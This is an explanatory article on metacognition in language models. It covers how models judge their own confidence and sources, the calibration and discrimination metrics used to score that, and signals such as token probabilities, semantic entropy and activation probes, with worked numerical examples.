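# Self-knowledge and meta-reasoning in AI systems: how models assess their own beliefs and sources

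## What a system needs in order to know how far to trust itself

Metacognition is the capacity of a system to assess its own thinking and use that assessment to decide what to do next. The concept comes from psychology, where the assessment is called monitoring and its use is called control. For example, a system monitors itself when it estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and exercises control when it uses that estimate to decide whether to check, stop, switch method or ask. In artificial intelligence, the subject covers whether a program can tell which of its answers are likely to be right, how far it should rely on the documents it reads, and whether either judgment changes its behaviour. Language model researchers took up the concept around 2023. In their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition, with many papers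 using the word more loosely for any model that rereads and revises its own output.

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as search or code execution. Suppose a user asks one what year a small regional museum opened. The agent can answer immediately from what it learned in training, search the web first, which takes time and money, or say that it does not know. If it finds a page with a different year, it has to decide which year to believe. The best choice depends on how likely the remembered year and the page are each to be correct, and the agent has to estimate both probabilities itself.

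### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For the museum question, a model might put 60% on "1962", 25% on "1968" and spread the rest over other years. If the program always picks the most likely token, the model gives much the same answer every time. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answers vary. How often they agree when the same question is asked repeatedly is called output consistency, and it gives a rough measure of the model's certainty. None of these numbers is the probability that the answer is true, because a mistake that many websites repeat can have a very high token probability.

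As a network processes text, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that it updates at each layer. Much of what they encode never appears in the answer. To detect this information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the answer is right, from the activations.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a large body of text. The model picks up facts and common errors as a by-product, and learns common facts more firmly than rare ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well. The scoring rule directly affects self-assessment. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess with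 any chance of being right has a higher expected score, so training favours guessing. Developers also use reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

Here, saying that a model believes the museum opened in 1962 means that it tends to give that year however the user words the question, and that its other answers fit with that date. This definition describes behaviour without implying consciousness, and it allows for weak or inconsistent beliefs.

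*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that writes the prompts, runs the tools and feeds the results back to the model. The harness can therefore supply a part of self-assessment that the model lacks.

### Monitoring and control

The two-part scheme goes back to Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), a study of how people judge and manage their own memories. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a working model of the object level. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta-level, and control carries it in the other direction, like listening and speaking on a telephone. Control can start, continue or end an activity, but it brings back no information, so it needs monitoring to guide it.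 A meta-level can also monitor the object level without changing it, a mechanism Nelson and Narens called "spylike".

Their account of how a person answers a general-knowledge question fits the museum case. A feeling of knowing comes first, before recall, and determines whether the person searches memory. If the search finds a candidate, the person compares confidence in it with a threshold and either says it or keeps looking. If the search finds nothing, the person weighs the remaining feeling of knowing against the effort of continuing. Rewards and penalties shift these thresholds. The experiments partly support this account, since people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched longer before giving up. The experiments also show that these judgments can be poor. Students told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it went on to recall 49% of the items.

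In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue that most current AI agents have no counterpart to the meta-level. Developers build agents from planning, memory, tools and control flow, and the usual self-correction loops revise a single answer without supervising the whole run. The paper proposes a way to measure agents but reports no experiments, though other work tests the separate pieces.

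### Five requirements

To choose well, the museum agent needs a signal that tracks whether its answers are correct, access to that signal, an honest report of it, a way to weigh sources, and a policy for acting on the result. Any of these can fail while the other four work.

A system with no internal signal of whether it is right can only report noise, however carefully it reports. In Nelson and Narens's first experiments, volunteers saw pairs of numbers and words once and then judged which of them they would recognise later. Their judgments barely changed on retesting, but predicted almost nothing about what they later recognised. The researchers eventually concluded that the pairs had never entered long-term memory firmly enough for anyone to monitor them. A similar lack of signal appears in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested 20 language models. After each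 answer, the model had to keep or withdraw it, and to bet or decline to bet that it was right. On six trick questions set in a world of invented words, 17 of the models got every answer wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. Six questions is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such uniform results.

A model also needs access to the information in its activations, which may not reach the process that writes its judgment of itself. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared several ways of detecting errors by the model Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. For mistakes that varied from sample to sample, the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 76% of the time, compared with 92% for a probe on its activations. Part of that gap arises because the probe, unlike the model, had learned from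 graded answers. A model's confidence may also reflect how hard a question would look to anyone, rather than anything specific to the model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) raises this concern and notes that good average calibration (agreement between confidence and accuracy) does not resolve it.

A report is honest if it matches the signal, whether or not the model intends it to. Even people's reports of confidence can fail to match it. Nelson and Narens described someone who thinks of two plausible answers and feels strongly about both, but reports low confidence in the one given because the other might be correct. For language models, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence was less accurate than calibrated token probabilities but still helped predict when a model would decline to answer. The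 paper attributes this to both measures being noisy, partial readings of a richer internal state. If so, a system can have better information about its own reliability than it reports.

An example with invented numbers shows how much weight the agent should give a source. Suppose it is 70% sure from memory that the answer is 1962, with 1968 as the only alternative, and it finds a page that gives 1968. If such pages are right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule compares 0.3 × 0.9 with 0.7 × 0.1, and the probability of 1968 rises to 79%. If they are right only 60% of the time, it rises to 39%, and the agent should stay with 1962. Suppose that, in this second case, the agent finds two more pages that copied 1968 from the first. The copies add no evidence, but if the agent treats them as independent, it will reach 59% and wrongly change its answer, even though it judged its own memory correctly.

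The evidence that current models fall short is most direct for the last requirement, a policy. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models for a confidence score before and after each problem. Both scores predicted which answers were right, but the models did not reliably reason for more or less time on problems they rated as doubtful. The researchers then put the missing policy into a harness. They used 100 graded problems to fit a simple rule that used the two scores to decide whether to accept an answer or try again. If the model tried again, the harness gave it its stated reasons for doubt from the previous attempt. On 1,859 questions in science, programming and image-based reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 48.3% correct to 56.9% with no change to its weights.

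Extra computation explains only part of this. The harness averaged 2.4 attempts per question and cost $0.78, against $0.29 for a single attempt. Making four attempts at every question and combining them cost $1.42 and reached 53.7%. The confidence scores also explain only part of it. The researchers' ablations, which removed parts of the harness in turn, suggested that the written feedback and the choice of what each new attempt could see contributed too.

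In Cacioli's results on policy, five of the 20 models, four of them versions of Google's Gemini, kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. Cacioli calls this consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no signal of whether it was right would behave the same way. DeepSeek R1 answered every scored question correctly in four of the tasks but withdrew more than 90% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at withdrawing its errors afterwards, with a withdrawal rate 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, yet when it could ask for a hint beforehand, it answered directly 98.6% of the time. The scoring, rather than a failure of control, may explain this. A hint halved the credit, so asking made sense only when the model's chance of answering correctly unaided was below about half, and Sonnet scored 0.91 on this task. *Causal Evidence that Language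 Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that internal confidence helps determine when a model abstains, so a model may have a working policy for declining to answer even if it has none for allocating effort.

### Confident reports without access

People, too, give fluent accounts of mental processes they cannot observe. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the interviewer suggested it. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. Cues of this kind doubled the rate of the intended answers (in this case, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students said they chose Tide because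 it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that such explanations come from general theories about what usually causes what. Their strongest evidence was that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. Such an explanation can be correct only when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some of the stocking shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that their studies did not show that people could never report accurately. A recent reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), objects that the experiment tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they can introspect on the deciding itself. Even on that narrower reading, a confident and sensible explanation is poor evidence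 of access to the cause. This is especially true of language models, which have learned from vast amounts of human text what a sensible explanation sounds like. Whether they have any introspective access is disputed.

### The circularity problem

A system that meets all five requirements still has to judge its beliefs with the faculties that produced them. Philosophers call an argument epistemically circular when it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises drawn from that source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives the standard examples. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared the procedure to asking a man whether he is honest, since he will say yes either way. Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver who wants to know whether her petrol gauge works. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right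 this time. After many such readings she infers that the gauge is reliable, even though a broken gauge would have passed the same test.

The philosopher William Alston argued that no one can avoid this circle for basic sources such as perception, memory and reasoning. Demanding proof of reliability before trusting any source leads to an older puzzle called the problem of the criterion, in which one must already know some truths to identify a reliable source, but must already have a reliable source to know any truths. The difficulty is more limited for a language model, because self-checking can reveal errors that vary between attempts, which show up as disagreement, though it misses errors the model makes every time.

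Tan and colleagues tested how well detectors catch self-consistent errors, where a model's main answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer, even if worded differently. Among detectors that needed no training, the best at catching errors that varied between samples measures how widely the samples differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, it ranked right answers above wrong ones 88% of the time when the errors varied, but 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, slightly worse than chance. The probe on the model's activations fell from 92% to 79%, so self-consistent errors somewhat resemble correct answers even in the activations. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent ones.

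Longer reasoning can reduce a model's errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch by asking again. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. On competition mathematics, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger one. This chance rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. Reasoning also shrank the share of problems on which fewer than half the sampled answers were right by a factor of 2.7, which roughly offset the harm that matching errors did to majority voting.

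A system needs outside information to break the circle. Roxanne could check the gauge against the number of litres that go in at the pump. A model can use feedback on outcomes, such as graded answers, test results for its code, or the results of its past forecasts. The 100 graded problems in Cao and colleagues' harness provided this kind of feedback, showing how reliable each model's confidence scores were.

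Independent evidence is the other remedy. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe on a second model's activations to the probe on Llama 3.1 8B raised their detection of self-consistent errors from 79% to 87%. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reports gains from comparing two models' answers even when the second model is weaker. To save money, its method uses the second model only when the first model's samples agree moderately, so it doesn't check unanimous errors, for which a second opinion would be most useful.

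Both remedies have limits. Models trained on much the same web pages will share some mistakes, and a search result is not independent if the model learned its error from the same page. Feedback shows that a system is reliable only in conditions like those in which the feedback was gathered. Alston similarly defined a reliable source as one that yields mostly true beliefs in the situations people normally meet, though not in every possible one. Tan and colleagues saw this effect on a small scale when they trained a probe on trivia and applied it to the science questions. Its success with self-consistent errors fell from 79% to 73%.

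## How self-knowledge is scored

Researchers can also use a set of graded questions, like the 100 that Cao and colleagues used to fit their rule, to measure how well a model assesses itself. For each answer, they record a confidence p between 0 and 1 and a result y, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence can be a number the model states, a token probability or a measure of how consistent its outputs are. The same scoring formulas apply to all three, but the choice of formula can change which model scores best.

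Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence every time. Model B gives 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 57 of them right. It gives 60% on the other 40 and gets 13 right.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.148 | 0 |

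Model A is perfectly calibrated, but Model B is more useful. Someone who accepts only the answers Model B gives with 90% confidence gets 60 answers, three of them wrong, and discards 13 correct ones. Model A's confidence is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to accept.

### Calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin k:

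ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. For Model B, this gives 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.325 − 0.60| = 0.14. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models, therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy. This is +0.08 for Model B, which is overconfident overall but slightly underconfident on the questions where its confidence is higher.

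ECE also depends on how answers are grouped into bins. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) calculated GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For the same answers and confidences, the ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. The curve plots the share of right answers above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model B's 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,539 of them and the same confidence in 522, so AUROC is (1,539 + 522/2) / 2,100, or about 0.86.

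AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged. A model can therefore separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well while stating badly wrong probabilities. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B in a way that made it almost always state a confidence of 5% or 95%. Its AUROC was 0.774, but it was right on 77% of the answers it rated at 95% and on 22% of those it rated at 5%.

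AUROCs for factual questions typically fall between 0.70 and 0.85, according to a review of published results by Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. Withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce its error rate to 5% meant losing 52% of its correct answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at about 0.95 or higher. The loss also depends on how the model's confidences are distributed. For example, Model B, with an AUROC of 0.86, can cut its error rate from 30% to 5% while losing only 19% of its correct answers.

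### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and result:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. If the chance of being right is q and the model reports p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. This property also makes the score useful as a training reward. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can get a perfect 0, as Model A does, by always reporting its average accuracy, even when it has information that some answers are more doubtful than others.

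Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a way to split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

Outcome variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.21 for both models. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, and resolution is the variance of accuracy across those levels. Both terms are 0 for Model A. For Model B they are about 0.032 and 0.094, so its score is 0.21 + 0.032 − 0.094 = 0.148.

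Model B's miscalibration is easy to correct with graded answers. Replacing every 90% with 95% and every 60% with 32.5% removes the calibration term and lowers the Brier score to 0.116. No such replacement helps Model A, because it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

The Brier score mixes self-assessment with accuracy, so a model can score well without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. A model that gets 95% of its answers right and always reports 95% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than Model B. For comparison, someone who guesses on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence can expect 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would give unduly good scores to models that refuse the hardest questions.

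### Removing the effect of task skill

AUROC also tends to rise with skill at the task. A person who guesses every answer cannot tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, even if they assess themselves well on other tasks. Psychologists separate self-assessment from task skill using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made from noisy evidence.

Consider a model that judges whether claims are true or false. The theory assumes that each claim produces some amount of internal evidence, which is higher on average for true claims than for false ones, and that the model answers "true" when the evidence passes a threshold. The model's skill, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it from the answers:

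d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score d′ is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims that the model calls true, F is the share of false claims that it calls true, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that is right 84% of the time on both kinds of claim has a d′ of about 2, and one that is right 69% of the time on both has a d′ of about 1.

An ideal observer in this theory is more confident the further the evidence lies from the threshold. If it has no bias towards either answer, its AUROC works out at about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and 0.80 when d′ is 2. Meta-d′ runs this calculation backwards. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the observed pattern of confidence on right and wrong answers. The M-ratio compares it with actual skill:

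M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the decision, while 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence is lost. Fleming and Lau call this ratio metacognitive efficiency. It can exceed 1 if confidence reflects information that the decision did not.

AUROC and the M-ratio can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a weak model has a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 1, while a strong model has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5. The weak model has the higher M-ratio, 1 against 0.75, but the strong model has the higher AUROC, about 0.73 against 0.66. The strong model's confidence is more useful for filtering out wrong answers, even though it uses a smaller share of the available evidence.

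Human data suggest that the correction mostly works. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared easy and hard versions of the same two-choice tasks. On the easy versions, AUROC was on average 2.29 standard deviations higher, while the M-ratio was 0.18 lower, so the M-ratio overcorrects slightly. The standard method assumes two possible answers, normally distributed evidence with equal spread for both, and roughly constant difficulty. But most language model benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and many have more than two possible answers.

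A more basic problem is that H, F and d′ have no obvious meaning for open-ended questions such as "What year did the museum open?", which do not divide into true and false cases. A researcher can instead calculate d′ from how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. But that separation is already a measure of confidence, so the M-ratio no longer compares confidence with an independent measure of skill.

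The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used this substitute on trivia questions and reported that four small models ranked in opposite orders on AUROC and M-ratio. Mistral 7B came first on AUROC (0.861) and last on M-ratio (0.852), while Gemma 2 9B came last on AUROC (0.752) and tied for first on M-ratio (1.048). The survey by Liu and colleagues repeats this finding, but Cacioli has since withdrawn the M-ratio for open-ended answers, saying it is undefined there. A reversal is still mathematically possible on two-choice tasks, but this study is no longer an example of one.

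The revised paper's measure is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, divided by the entropy of correctness. This is the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that knowing the confidence removes. It is 0 for Model A and about 39% for Model B. The measure doesn't require a two-choice decision, but it doesn't compare confidence with what an ideal observer of equal skill could achieve. It ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both of the study's datasets.

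Cacioli also found that the original automatic grader had rejected many right answers, particularly from the wordiest model. These errors had helped create an apparent pattern in which more accurate models had less informative confidence. With an improved grader, the pattern disappeared on one of the two datasets, but a hand check found that 18.4% of the answers this grader rejected were right. Such errors affect all the measures above, because a confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

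### How the way of asking changes the score

Researchers usually measure stated confidence by asking a model for a number from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang did this with six models, using questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on 79% of those.

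They then changed the scale and kept the rest of the request the same. The reported M-ratio was higher with a 0–20 scale than with 0–100 for all six main models and a seventh, Llama 3 8B. The gains ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B. ECE also fell in all six main models, while accuracy stayed about the same. A 0–5 scale produced the lowest M-ratios.

Removing unneeded precision cannot explain much of this gain, because 89% to 97% of replies on the 0–100 scale were already multiples of five, which correspond to the steps on a 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang suggest that models favour certain numbers because those numbers are common in training text. In two models whose token probabilities they could inspect, multiples of five received more than 92% of the probability on the 0–100 scale but less than 70% on the 0–20 scale.

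Models also adapted poorly to unusual scales. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, replies still clustered near the top, and M-ratios fell by 0.16 to 0.23. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the range.

The efficiency figures need caution, because Dai and Wang calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence given to right and wrong answers. Their formula for meta-d′ is what Fleming and Lau call type 2 d′. It assumes that confidence is normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers. This is generally false, so an overall shift towards higher or lower confidence ratings can change the result. The published ratios also imply a d′ of about 2 for every model, although accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%, so dividing by d′ did very little to adjust for differences in accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that the scale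 affects the scores, but weaker evidence that a 0–20 scale better reveals what a model knows about itself. Comparisons between models are safest when the studies used the same scale.

### Matching accuracy or matching internal uncertainty

All the measures so far compare a model's confidence with whether its answers are correct. Faithful calibration instead compares the confidence a model expresses with its internal certainty, often called intrinsic confidence. Researchers can estimate intrinsic confidence from how consistent the model's outputs are. Yona and colleagues explain that, on this view, "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

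The usual score comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). It splits a response into L separate claims and gives each one a decisiveness d, meaning how certain the wording sounds, and an intrinsic confidence c, both between 0 and 1:

Faithfulness = 1 − (1/L) × Σ |dᵢ − cᵢ|

Suppose the museum agent writes, "The museum is in Norway and opened in 1962." If every sample agrees on Norway but only 60% agree on 1962, and the wording is fully decisive about both, faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. Changing the end to "and probably opened in 1962", which has a decisiveness of 0.7, raises faithfulness to 0.95. The score falls when a model hedges claims its samples agree on or flatly states claims they disagree on.

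A model whose samples nearly always agree could get a high average just by never hedging. Researchers therefore often average the scores within each level of intrinsic confidence, then combine those averages. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose expressed confidence is random or constant. This baseline is correct for a model that always expresses full certainty, if the levels are evenly spread and count equally. Under the same conditions, a model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75, so a score above 0.5 does not by itself show that expressed confidence follows intrinsic confidence.

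Faithfulness and accuracy differ most clearly when a model consistently makes the same error. A model that gives the same wrong year in every sample, without hedging, gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1 and the worst possible Brier score, also 1. Conversely, suppose a model's answer to each question in a group is the same in every sample, but only 40% of its answers are right. Stating 40% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated but unfaithful to the model's internal certainty.

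Adjusting a model's confidence to match its accuracy requires graded answers, but faithfulness depends only on the model's own outputs, so researchers can measure it on questions whose answers nobody knows. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) treats faithful expression as a way to make a model's existing beliefs explicit and leaves their correctness to other parts of training. Users can treat a faithful report of doubt as a warning, but a model can also faithfully report certainty about a false belief.

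## From signals inside the model to a stated confidence

Research on whether language models can tell which of their answers are right largely goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to four of Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated when the prompt listed the lettered options before they chose. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, partly because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

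In a second experiment, the model answered a question, and the researchers then asked it whether its answer was true or false. They used the probability it assigned to "true", which they called P(True), as its confidence. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code.

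In a third experiment, the model predicted whether it would answer a question correctly before giving any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to a training set. They then added an output to the model and trained the model to predict the label. This output, P(IK), is the estimated probability that the model will answer correctly. The table gives the scores for the largest model, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on the first four tasks.

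| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The model trained on trivia could separate the arithmetic questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, but its Brier score there was poor because its probabilities were miscalibrated. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to almost everything. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that P(IK) might reflect only a question's general difficulty.

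### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are the cheapest signal, because the model computes them anyway. For an answer of n tokens, a common measure is the average log-probability:

(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier text)

Averaging stops answers from scoring worse just because they contain more tokens. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) calculated this average for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The average separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the model's stated confidence.

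The measure works best when each possible answer is a single token, such as an option letter. In free text, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct but divide the probability between them, so each wording can have a low probability even when their combined probability is high. Training on human preferences can also distort the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found very poor calibration in models trained this way, but largely corrected it by dividing the scores behind the probabilities by 2.5, which flattens the distribution. Many commercial services do not provide token probabilities.

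### Output consistency and semantic entropy

Sampling the same question several times avoids the problem of wording, provided that someone groups the answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, did this with a measure of how widely the meanings vary. A program samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so that "1962" and "It opened in 1962" count as one answer. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is:

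H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the museum agent answers ten times, giving 1962 six times, 1968 three times and 1970 once. The semantic entropy of these answers is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed.

Measuring semantic entropy this way requires generating ten answers instead of one and comparing them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a version that takes less computation, in which a probe learns to estimate the entropy from the model's activations. Once trained, the probe needs no repeated sampling.

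Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure to catch only confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are arbitrary and so change from sample to sample. If a model gives the same wrong year in all ten samples, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the year were right. This is why the best sampling-based detector that Tan and colleagues tested did slightly worse than chance on errors that a model repeats.

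A model can get many questions wrong every time it is asked. When Cacioli sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions, the model got all ten right on 48.2% of the questions and all ten wrong on 36.5%. The wrong answers to a question may have differed, so the second figure is an upper limit on how often the model repeated the same error ten times. Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for "self-consistency" on a separate set of 1,000 questions, but that score is based on how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires the answer key, so an agent that can only count how many samples agree would do worse.

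A model may easily abandon an answer that it consistently gets right. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3 30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced accuracy to 33.8%. For instance, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 until its supposed peers favoured Jacob Palis.

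They proposed to test related facts as well, such as other details of Viana's career. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for m related questions:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Among questions that Qwen3 always answered correctly, a milder test of peer pressure lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points for the 35% with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35% with the lowest. The score is some guide to which facts the model will still get right under pressure. But the calculation requires correct answers to about eight related questions for every fact, and ten samples of each, so an agent could not calculate the score for a question whose answer nobody has checked.

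### Probes on activations

A linear probe multiplies each activation at a chosen layer and token by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to graded answers so that the total is high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. Once fitted, the probe needs only one run of the model and negligible extra arithmetic.

Cacioli compared several signals on the same 1,000 trivia questions. Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, because the model stated nearly maximum confidence on 97.7% of the questions. The entropy of its first token's probabilities scored 0.701. A probe on the last token of the answer scored 0.619 at the first layer, 0.837 at a middle layer and 0.805 at the last layer.

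*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar gap for Qwen2-VL 2B, which answers questions about images. The researchers degraded the images in various ways. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, including one with dim images in which it was right only 22% of the time. A confidence measure taken from inside the model detected its errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.99. The individual figures are imprecise because each condition had about 100 images, but stated confidence is of little use if it barely changes when accuracy falls this far.

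A probe's main weakness is that it learns from particular questions and may not transfer to others, as the P(IK) results show. Tan and colleagues found that probes also miss some repeated errors, though far fewer than sampling does. A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information. Kumaran and colleagues could use activations at many points in a prompt to predict whether an answer was right, but at several of those points, changing the activations had no effect on the model's stated confidence.

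### Recognising a name

To find out which information a model uses, researchers change its activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They found features that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. Strengthening the features for unknown entities could make the model refuse questions about familiar ones, while strengthening those for known entities could make it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders came from a model that had only been pretrained, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that later training repurposed an existing mechanism.

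In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features and mapped how these affect one another. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of him. The map suggests that "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and that an unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "basketball".

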